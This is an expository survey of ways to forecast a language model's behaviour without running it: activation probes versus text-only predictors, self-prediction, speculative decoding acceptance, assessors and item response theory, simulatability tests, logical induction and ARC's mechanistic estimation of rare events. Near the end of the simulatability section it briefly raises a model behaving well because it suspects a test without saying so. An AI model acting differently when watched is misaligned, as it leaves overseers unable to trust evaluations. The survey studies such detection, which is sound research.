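A probe may only detect that a question is long or about a hard topic. Ashok and May's main experiments don't rule this out, because they compare the probes only with chance and with full runs. A better comparison is a predictor that reads only the prompt and is trained on the same outcomes.

Several groups have compared probes, which make predictions from a model's internal activations, with predictors that use only the text. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, predicted whether a model's chain of thought would reach the right answer to a math problem. Their text-only predictor was BERT, a small language model, and they balanced their data so that guessing would be right half the time. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used word frequencies as the text-only predictor. Moreno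 Cencerrado and colleagues used embeddings from an OpenAI model, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They trained both predictors on trivia questions, then tested them on trivia and other subjects. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, predicted the length of answers and compared the probe with word frequencies and prompt length.

| Source | Model and task | Probe | Text only |
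|---|---|---|---|
| Afzal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, olympiad problems | 76.4% right | 69.1% right |
| Afzal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, school exam problems | 69.1% right | 66.2% right |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, math | AUROC 0.84 | AUROC 0.64 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B with little reasoning, math | AUROC 0.78 | AUROC 0.68 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | AUROC 0.80 | AUROC 0.85 |
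| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, which country a city is in | AUROC 0.73 | AUROC 0.66 |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, length on grade-school math | Off by 42 tokens | Off by 51 tokens |

The probes usually predict better than methods that use only the text, but the text accounts for much of their success. On the olympiad problems, BERT achieves nearly three quarters of the probe's improvement over guessing. Comparing a probe with a weak baseline can hide this. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether a model's code will pass its tests, compared with 0.66 for prompt length. But on tasks from the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues' word-frequency predictor scored above 0.8 for some models, while length scored about 0.6.

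A stronger text-based predictor can eliminate a probe's advantage. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a language model trained to judge the visible text, including the first part of the answer, predicted correctness about as well as a probe did. The probe's apparent contribution was also about three times as large when the test didn't account for the question's difficulty.

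Probes have the clearest advantage on unfamiliar factual questions. The text-only predictor in *No Answer Needed* had learned which kinds of trivia a model gets wrong, but that helped little with questions about cities or birth years. The probe's direction generalized better to these questions, and questions that a model answered with "I don't know" were at its far negative end.

A developer who only wants a forecast may not care whether it relies on the question's difficulty or on something subtler. But if the question's text is enough to make the forecast, the developer doesn't need to run the network at all.

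### What activations reveal about the coming answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested how much of a response they could predict from a model's activations on the prompt. They trained small nonlinear probes on four families of models with seven or eight billion weights. They used the probes to predict features such as the length of the answer, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after writing an explanation. All the predictions beat chance, including on datasets that the probes had not seen in training. Within each family, the probes worked better on larger models.

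Dong and colleagues call this planning, but a correlation doesn't show that the model uses the information. An opening sentence about a pond makes a duck more likely to appear later, and a probe could pick that up from the words. Experiments that change the activations give better evidence. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear probe could predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, in some cases before the model wrote any reasoning. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model's written reasoning often justified the new decision.

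Length is a useful target because companies that run models need to schedule many requests on the same processors. Merzouk and colleagues' results also show how close the probe came to the limit on predicting length before the first token. At that point, the activations are the same for every run of a prompt, but random sampling gives answers of different lengths. On Llama's grade-school math answers, guessing the median length of nine other runs of the same prompt was off by 35 tokens on average, and guessing one fixed length for all prompts was off by 59. The probe was off by 42, so it achieved about 69% of the improvement possible without seeing any of the answer.

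A probe can also update its estimate as the model writes its answer. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, updating reduced the error by more than one token compared with counting down from the initial estimate. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", which usually signals that it is about to revise its reasoning, the estimated remaining length jumped by 73 tokens on average. The data don't show whether the jump reflects the extra work ahead or only the word itself. The study also left out every response that reached the length limit, so it doesn't establish how well probes detect the longest runs, which would be the most useful to predict.

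### Answers that depend on reasoning not yet done

Success becomes harder to predict when the model does more of its work after the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. Its success rate on math rose from 86.6% at the lowest level to 92.0% at the highest, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still scored 0.76 at the highest level, so the activations held some information that the linear probe missed. However, the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one at predicting the exact success rate over repeated attempts.

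These forecasts were imperfect but still useful for choosing between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to send each problem to a model that was likely to solve it, and matched their best single model on one math benchmark while cutting costs by up to 70%.

Waiting for part of the reasoning doesn't always improve the prediction. Afzal and colleagues' probe was right about 76% of the time for Llama on olympiad problems, both before the first token and after the last. On algebra problems, its accuracy rose from 60% to 69%, but it was only 66% when the model had written nine tenths of the answer and little computation was left to save. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. But they used probes trained on prompts at all these positions, so the dip may partly come from activations in the middle of an answer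 differing from those in the prompt.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) describes a task where the prompt's activations gave a probe no usable information. Each problem listed several candidates in the same role, and the model had to follow a chain of two rules to find the right one. Qwen3.5-4B answered correctly in 98.7% of 1,040 runs after writing out its reasoning. The probe, applied at the end of the prompt, picked the model's final answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% by chance.

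The probe became accurate only when the model was about to write the answer. Its accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. To find out what such a probe detects, Han and colleagues looked at places where the model was about to mention a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. There, one probe identified the next candidate 97% of the time, while another identified the final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. A probe in the middle of a chain of thought may therefore be detecting the next few words instead of the final answer.

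They also found the opposite in one case. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions, a different kind of probe read the final answer more accurately than it read the next candidate. The model, task and probe all changed at once, so the reason is unclear. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a result between these two. Probes predicted a model's decision to intervene only slightly better than a text classifier before the reasoning, but much better after it.

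A probe can fail even when there is a shortcut to the answer. In Han and colleagues' task, a short program that applies the rules would predict the model's answer 98.7% of the time with hardly any computation. The probe failed because the model hadn't yet computed the answer, or at least not in a form the probe could read.

### New inputs and rare behaviors

Probes often fail on inputs that differ from their training examples. The correctness probes in *No Answer Needed* that were trained on trivia also worked on other factual questions, but they were close to chance on grade-school math, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.60 across the six models. More training data didn't help. In Merzouk and colleagues' tests, length probes trained on ordinary questions beat a constant guess in 29 of 44 transfers to another dataset. Probes trained on counting exercises beat it in only 2 of 28, both times on another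 counting exercise.

Abstaining doesn't fully protect against this, because the threshold for abstaining is also calibrated on familiar data. When Ashok and May trained and calibrated their probes on other datasets, the system skipped 81% of the forward passes on average and lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. Probes that are too confident on unfamiliar questions would produce this result, though the test covered fewer kinds of task.

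An alarm can also be accurate but late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) studied probes that check each token for signs that a response will get stuck in a loop. On a Mistral model, they detected 99% of failures, but the first alarm usually came after the loop had started. In a harder test, the probes gave advance warning of only 20% of failures on a Llama model and 12% on Mistral.

Probes also raise many false alarms when the behavior is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, and a probe catches 90% of these prompts while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million prompts, it flags about 10,100, of which only 90 are real cases. A flagged prompt is therefore almost always harmless, but the flags are still useful for deciding which prompts to run in full. For the long answers described above, processing every prompt and running only the flagged ones in full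 takes about 6% of the computation of running them all, and finds 90 of the 100 cases. Collecting 100 real examples to train the probe would take about a million ordinary runs, unless the developer can produce the behavior on purpose, and examples produced that way may not have the same activations as natural ones.

### Asking the model what it would do

A developer can also ask the model to predict its own behavior. This takes about as much computation as a probe if the model replies with a word or two, but it may take as long as the task itself if the model first reasons about what it would do.

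Models that haven't been trained to predict their own outputs do it poorly. When Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their answers, the estimates were far less accurate than the probes'. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues asked models about properties of their responses to hypothetical prompts. Before training on this task, only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and the difference was slight.

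They then trained each model on records of its own behavior, and trained other models on the same records. A model usually predicted itself better than another model predicted it, which they took as evidence that it had access to information about itself that the records didn't contain. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a competing explanation, which is that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself. On this view, a close copy would predict it just as well.

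A newer test, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behavior. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's response. Each learned from records of its own behavior and, separately, from the other's. Training helped a lot, but the model trained on another's records did as well as the one trained on its own.

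In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reached a similar conclusion about experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did at least as well. On one three-label task, such a classifier was right 50% of the time and Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time. For forecasting, good records of past behavior seem to matter more than which model uses them.

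### Speculative decoding as a measure of predictability

In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next tokens and a large model checks them, so the share of guesses accepted also measures how much of the text was easy to predict. If each of k guesses has the same independent chance a of being accepted, one check produces (1 − a^(k+1))/(1 − a) tokens on average, including one that the large model supplies.

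Drafting also takes time, and *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) presents the speedup as a trade-off between accepted tokens and drafting time. In the earlier example, with a = 0.8 and four guesses, each check produced 3.4 tokens. If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, four guesses and a check take 1.2 times as long as one pass, so generation is about 2.8 times as fast.

When the large model samples its tokens at random, the software compares the probabilities p and q that the large and small models gave the small model's guess. It always accepts the guess if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement so that the output still follows the large model's probabilities. Suppose the large model gives "Queens" a probability of 70% and "New York" 30%, while the small model gives each 50%. Adding the lower probability for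 each token gives 50% + 30%, so 80% of guesses are accepted, even though the best possible prediction of the sampled token would be right only 70% of the time. For sampled text, the acceptance rate therefore measures how closely the small model's probabilities match the large model's, rather than how often it can predict the exact token.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, compared six draft models on ten benchmarks after training them all on the same data. The large models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. With the 8B model sampling and up to 16 tokens per check, the averages for three types of draft model were:

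| Type of draft model | Tokens per check, more predictable tasks | Tokens per check, less predictable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses one token at a time | 5.35 | 3.67 |
| Guesses a whole block at once | 5.72 | 3.27 |
| Guesses a block, then adjusts each token to the ones before it | 6.36 | 3.55 |

For the last type, the formula above gives acceptance rates of about 85% and 72%. The subject of a task is a poor guide to its predictability. Of the ten benchmarks, short programming problems were the most predictable and repairs to real software the least, though both are coding tasks. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, found the highest acceptance in open-ended chat, even though the token probabilities were most spread out there. Acceptance depends on how well the two models agree as well as on how uncertain the large model is.

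Within a text, rejections tended to occur where the large model was uncertain. Some of these are harmless choices between synonyms, but others may be the forking tokens described earlier, where a different choice leads to a different answer. The outcome can therefore be unpredictable even when the acceptance rate is high.

The rate also depends on constant correction. All six draft models use the large model's activations, and each new round starts from text that the large model has checked. Without these checks, a draft model with an 85% acceptance rate would have less than one chance in ten million of making 100 guesses in a row that the large model would accept. At the rates in the table, drafting with checks reduces the 10,000 successive passes for a long answer to between 1,600 and 3,100.

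The work on rejected guesses matters more when a server is busy. The best methods made Qwen3-8B about three times as fast when it handled one request at a time. With 64 requests at once and 16 tokens per check, most of them made it at most 10% faster, because the processors had little spare capacity for guesses that might be wrong.

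## Predicting behavior from the outside

A developer with records of a network's past behavior can try to predict what it will do on a new input without running it. This doesn't require access to the network's weights or activations, so it also works for models that outsiders can use only through a company's website or programming interface.

### Learning from a record of successes and failures

Researchers build an outside predictor much as they train a probe, from many runs with recorded outcomes, but they give it the text of each input or a short list of features instead of the network's activations. They then test it on inputs it hasn't seen. If these come from the same datasets as the training inputs, the predictor may do well just by recognizing the type of question. A stricter test leaves whole tasks or datasets out of the training data.

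Researchers call a program that predicts a model's success on individual questions an assessor. A model's average score doesn't provide such predictions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on a mathematics competition doesn't help predict which of two problems the model will solve, even if one is very easy and the other very hard.

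A model whose mistakes are predictable can be more useful than one that makes fewer mistakes. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores a model together with an assessor that predicts its mistakes, by how many questions the assessor has to reject to keep the error rate on the rest below a chosen limit. Suppose model A is right on 90% of questions but its assessor can't tell which, while model B is right on only 80% but its assessor predicts every mistake. If the limit is 5%, A is unusable, because about 10% of its answers are wrong whichever questions the assessor accepts. B can answer about 84% of the questions, made up of the 80% it gets right and another 4% it gets wrong, which the limit allows.

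### Rating questions on general scales

Zhou and colleagues looked for features that would still be informative on unfamiliar tasks. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales. Eleven concern abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, five concern fields of knowledge, and two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A 19th number is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

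GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions, from Babbage-002, which got 10% right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science is 4.3. Comparing abilities with demands gives a rough forecast. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds its ability on that scale.

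For better forecasts, they trained a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) to predict success from the 19 numbers. They compared it with two assessors that used the question's text. One averaged standard numerical vectors for the words, and the other was a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives each assessor's AUROC, averaged over the 15 models and weighted toward the more accurate ones.

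| Where the test questions came from | Ratings on the scales | Word vectors | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tasks as in training | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model. Some of the success on these tasks probably comes from differences between tasks, as it did for the coding agents in an earlier section. Those differences can't explain the last row, because the assessor had no results from those benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the ratings kept about three quarters of their advantage over guessing, while the word vectors lost all of theirs.

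The probabilities also stayed fairly accurate. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates grew from about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks to about 4 on new benchmarks, while the fine-tuned model's gap grew from about 4 to about 12. So even where the assessor is poor at predicting which questions a model will fail, it can estimate reasonably well how many the model will fail.

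Reasoning models were harder to predict on new benchmarks. The ratings' AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their data, which included few questions hard enough for the strongest models. Long chains of thought alone don't explain it, because o1 was nearly as predictable as GPT-4o on familiar tasks. The preprint appeared in March 2025, and *Nature* published the study on April 1, 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The problem has grown since the preprint, because even the 2025 models often succeeded at level 5, and the best models now available are far ahead of o1.

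### What the forecast costs

Training the random forest took four seconds for each model it had to predict, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on one graphics processor. But a large language model produces the ratings, and that work counts too. In the earlier example, the prompt has 500 tokens and the answer has 10,000. If a rating model of the same size reads the prompt once for each of the 18 scales, it processes 9,000 tokens, not counting the rubrics, whose keys and values it can store and reuse. The run processes 10,500, so the forecast saves only about 14% of the work. With a 100-token answer, the forecast would take 15 times as much work as the run.

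Zhou and colleagues report that six of the scales predict almost as well as all of them, which would reduce the 9,000 tokens to 3,000. The ratings also don't depend on the model being tested, so one set can be reused for any number of models. An assessor that reads the prompt once takes much less computation. With eight billion weights, it would use about 0.5% of the operations that a 70-billion-weight model needs for the long answer, but this kind of assessor did worse on new tasks.

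### Which tasks an agent will solve

Predictors of coding agents often use item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. In the simplest version, the chance of success is

```
p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))
```

In a simple item response model, an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. Researchers estimate ability and difficulty from past results, so they have no difficulty estimate for a task that nobody has attempted. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) instead estimates difficulty from the problem statement, the state of the code, the tests and the reference solution. It also separates an agent's ability into contributions from its language model and its scaffold. It makes useful forecasts for new tasks and for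 new combinations of model and scaffold.

This approach depends on difficulty being a stable property of a task, and for coding it largely is. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) measured the correlation between the outcomes of repeated attempts at the same task and found at least 0.71 in all four datasets. If an agent solves half of all tasks, a correlation of 0.71 means that two attempts at the same task end the same way about 86% of the time. Difficulty was also similar across scaffolds. On 7,102 tasks, one scaffold solved 47% and another 33% with models from the same family, but the tasks ranked similarly by success rate under both, with a correlation of 0.67.

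*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also finds that success is predictable from fixed properties of a task, but one of its three groups of features describes the reference solution. Those features are available to a benchmark's designers, who have the solution, but not to a developer who wants to know whether an agent can fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

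### Predicting the answer to an altered question

Simulatability tests require predicting a network's answer, not just whether it will succeed. A person or another model sees an input and the network's answer, then predicts the network's answer to an altered input. Researchers use these tests mainly to evaluate explanations. In the version that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes, the predictor guesses first without an explanation and then with one, and any gain in accuracy measures how useful the explanation was.

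Yanda Chen and colleagues introduced the test for language models' own explanations in 2023. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates their idea with a model that says dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect the same model to say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation misled the reader about the model, even though both answers are right.

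In newer tests, explanations helped people very little. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 700 questions. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. On questions that reversed an assumption in the original question, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than chance. Some switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the new question.

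Language models gained more from the same kind of explanation, about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and models. But the models could decline to guess, so some of their gain may have come only from guessing more often when they had an explanation.

Explanations based on a network's activations have not done better. *Would this change your answer?*, cited earlier on self-prediction, looked for odd behavior in models' responses to real users' prompts. An AI agent then edited the prompts to find the cause. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30.

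The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs. Claude Opus 4.8 judged these claims from the original conversation, with or without a tool for interpreting the model's activations. One tool answered questions about the activations, one described them in words, and one split them into labeled features. None of the tools helped. They changed the AUROC on Gemma by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings the researchers chose. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never that one caused the other.

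This doesn't show that activations lack the information, since better tools might extract it. The best achievable score is also unknown, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the model. The claims were probably easier than average because the researchers had filtered out unstable behavior, such as a story whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna after trivial rewording.

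Training models on the results of such experiments, as the previous section described, helped more than the tools did. It also improved their predictions about conversations from a different source, and about whether a hint in the prompt had changed an answer. Producing the records for one small model cost about $26,000, although anyone with access to the model can check a single edit by running it. The researchers therefore see their test as practice for questions that nobody can settle this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

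### Logical induction

All these predictors assign probabilities to the result of a computation that someone could run. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about such a result. As *Inductive Coherence* (2016) explains, a coherent set of probabilities gives every theorem a probability of 1. If a certain program outputs 7, the statement that it does is a theorem, so its probability has to be 1 even before anyone has run the program.

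In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard that a program with limited computing time can meet. They imagine a market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the probability assigned to the statement. Every day, a theorem prover announces more results and the prices change. The traders are programs that choose their trades in polynomial time. The market is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

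Before a proof is found, the market values traders' shares by working out what they would be worth in every combination of truths and falsehoods still possible given what the prover has announced. In an example from *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), once the prover has shown that P and Q are not both true, one share in P and one in Q are together worth at most $1.

Cellular automata show what this standard guarantees. Suppose that on day n the market prices the statement that a certain cell is black at step 2^n. Running the automaton that far takes exponentially many operations, more than the traders can perform. But in the column next to the center of Rule 150, a cell's color depends on whether the step number in binary ends in an even or odd number of 0s. Since 2^n ends in n 0s, the color alternates from day to day. A trader who knew this could profit forever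 if the prices didn't reflect it, so they must approach $0 and $1 on alternate days, long before anyone could have run the automaton to check. No such pattern is known for Rule 30's center column. If half of these cells are black and no polynomial-time strategy can do better than chance, the price must approach 50 cents.

A logical inductor therefore learns every shortcut of this kind that a fast program could use, and assigns appropriate probabilities where there is none. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that it learns to predict theorems before the theorem prover it learns from proves them.

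These guarantees hold only in the limit. The standard forbids unlimited profits but allows any finite profit, so the prices can be wrong on any finite number of days. If someone replaced the first billion days of prices with random numbers, the market would still be a logical inductor. The guarantees therefore don't limit how wrong a forecast can be when a developer needs one about a particular network next week.

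Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is also far too slow to use. It simulates more and more possible traders and looks for prices at which their combined trades would make almost no profit, whichever statements turn out to be true. With 100 undecided statements, it may have to consider 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of true and false. The algorithm shows that the standard can be met, but people who want actual forecasts have to train something like Zhou and colleagues' random forest, which has no such guarantee.

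### Inputs unlike any in the record

If an outside predictor does well with much less work than running the network, there is a shortcut for the question it answers, at least on the tested inputs. Other questions about the same runs may have no shortcut, as with coarse-grained automata. An assessor that always predicted correctly whether o1 would solve a problem still couldn't predict a word of its solution, or which wrong answer it would give. For long texts, a partial prediction can be useful. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* gives the example of knowing that a summary will mention the opening ceremony, which rules out most possible summaries without identifying the actual one.

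The shortcut may also fail on inputs unlike those in the records, which is the most serious objection to predicting from them. The most important forecasts concern situations that have never come up, such as a new kind of attack or an agent's first access to a company's bank account. If a network makes no serious mistake on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only for inputs from the same source.

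*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) studied models that estimate facts about individual cases in a dataset, such as one person's answer to a survey question. The models' accuracy varied widely even between questions about the same dataset, so good results on questions with known answers were a poor guide to how well a model would do on a question whose answers were missing.

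Like the probes in the previous section, though, a predictor can abstain on unfamiliar inputs, and the developer can run the network on those, if necessary in a copy of the environment where it can't do any damage. If the developer doesn't have the new input yet, they can't run the network on it either, so the predictor is no worse than running the network.

This answers the objection only if the predictor's features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Better features help, as Zhou and colleagues' results on new benchmarks show, but two inputs can match on every feature and still lead to different behavior. For example, renaming "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would hardly change a question's ratings on the 18 scales, yet it almost eliminated Gemma's mistake.

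## Estimating average behavior from the weights alone

Many questions about a network concern averages, such as what share of requests it refuses. Developers usually answer them by sampling, which means running the network on many randomly drawn inputs and counting the results. A mechanistic estimate replaces those runs with a single calculation on the weights.

### What sampling can measure

If the output of a single run varies with standard deviation σ, the average of N independent runs typically differs from the true average by about σ/√N. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and one more correct digit takes a hundred times as many. The formula doesn't include the network's size or structure. A large part of sampling's appeal is that a developer can use it without understanding the network.

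Sampling works badly for rare events. An event with probability p happens once in 1/p runs on average, but there is a 37% chance that it never happens in that many runs, and measuring p to within about 10% takes 100/p runs. The 70-billion-weight model from earlier sections needs about 1.5 × 10^15 operations to produce a 10,000-token answer. If a failure occurs in one answer in a billion, a developer would need about 1.5 × 10^24 operations on average to see it once, and a hundred times as many to measure the failure rate to within about 10%.

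### Splitting a rare event into parts

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to predict and prevent dangerous behavior in AI systems, wants to do much better than sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a program checks a model's outputs and raises an alarm only if three independent conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. The alarm's probability is then 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18, so seeing it once takes about 10^18 runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million runs each, or three million in total.

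Three million runs is a bare minimum. With a million runs per condition, the chance that all three conditions occur at least once is only about 25%, and if any one doesn't, the estimate is zero. With a hundred million runs per condition, the product would be accurate to within about 17%, and the total of 300 million runs would still be a tiny fraction of 10^18.

Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent, and the runs can't establish that. Suppose one input in ten billion is of an unusual kind that meets all three conditions. The alarm would then be a hundred million times more likely than that product, but three million runs would almost certainly include no such input. The evidence for independence has to come from the structure of the network and the checking program.

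### The matching sampling principle

The center conjectures that some analysis of this kind exists for every network. The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, describes the conjecture as saying that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the underlying structure can do at least as well.

The exact statement concerns an architecture, which is the layout of a network without its weights. The network M has weights θ and takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The goal is to estimate the average of M(c, x) over x. According to the matching sampling principle, every architecture has an estimating algorithm G, and every choice of weights has a piece of advice π, that together meet four conditions for any tolerance ε:

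- **Advice.** π is at most a constant times as long as θ.
- **Budget.** G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- **Error.** G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of M(c, x) over x, also averaged over contexts. Sampling achieves the same error with 1/ε² runs.
- **Method.** G is mechanistic.

The contexts are there so that the advice can't just be the answer. With enough possible contexts, a list of all the answers would be longer than the advice is allowed to be.

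The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic algorithm may run the network on some inputs, but it may not assume that the network behaves the same way on others. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs checked, out of 2^n possible inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no further advice has to answer 100/2^n, because it can correct the initial estimate only for the inputs it checked. To answer 1, it would need advice that explains why the network always outputs 1.

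The principle has three versions, which differ in where the weights and the advice come from:

| Version | Weights | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average case | Random | None |
| Worst case | Any | The best that exists, however hard it is to find |
| Train and explain | Produced by a training algorithm | Produced by a second algorithm that follows the training and takes at most a constant times as long |

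All three are conjectures in their general form, and proofs exist only for special cases of the first. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues call the general claim bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). The claim would imply, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

The standard is easy to meet for rare events. If an event has probability p and the budget allows fewer than about 1/p runs, an algorithm that always answers "zero" passes, because its squared error p² is less than ε²p. An algorithm could therefore match sampling and still provide no useful information about a rare catastrophe. The center hopes that an algorithm good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. It offers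 arguments for this but no proof.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

The center's main method so far is cumulant propagation, which it introduced in 2022. Wu and colleagues apply it to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a nonlinear function to each number separately. The inputs are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm tracks a summary of how the activations are distributed over all inputs, instead of following one input through the network.

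The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means of the activations, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian. The algorithm keeps cumulants up to some order K and, apart from a few corrections, drops the rest.

Multiplying by weights is the easy step because it has an exact formula. If the activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying them by a matrix W gives mean Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern, with k copies of W for the kth-order cumulant.

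The nonlinear function must be approximated. In a small example with K = 2, the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

```
z₁ = 0.6 x₁ + 0.8 x₂      h₁ = max(z₁, 0)
z₂ = x₁                   h₂ = max(z₂, 0)
y  = 3 h₁ − h₂
```

Both z₁ and z₂ are exactly Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 (for z₁, the variance is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1). The average of such a variable after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so the average of y is 3 × 0.399 − 0.399 = 0.798. This calculation is exact, as it always is for one hidden layer. Sampling would need about 23,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.01.

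Now suppose the network has a second hidden layer, which applies ReLU to y. To find the new average, the algorithm needs the variance of y, which depends on the covariance of h₁ and h₂. The covariance of z₁ and z₂ is 0.6, and after ReLU it becomes an infinite sum:

```
0.6/4 + 0.6²/(4π) + ... = 0.150 + 0.029 + ... = 0.180
```

The algorithm keeps only the first term. Since h₁ and h₂ each have variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341, its estimate of the variance of y is 9 × 0.341 + 0.341 − 6 × 0.150 = 2.51. The algorithm then treats y as Gaussian with mean 0.798 and this variance, which gives an average of 1.11 after ReLU. The true average is 0.90.

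Most of that error comes from treating y as Gaussian, since even the exact covariance would give 1.09. The distribution of y is far from Gaussian because y is exactly 0 whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens 35% of the time.

Width reduces both errors. In a wide network, each input to a ReLU is a sum of hundreds of small contributions, and by the central limit theorem such sums are close to Gaussian. Different units are also weakly correlated, with a typical correlation of about 1/√n at width n. At width 256 the correlation is about 1/16, so the first dropped term of the covariance is about 2% of the term the algorithm keeps, compared with 19% in the example.

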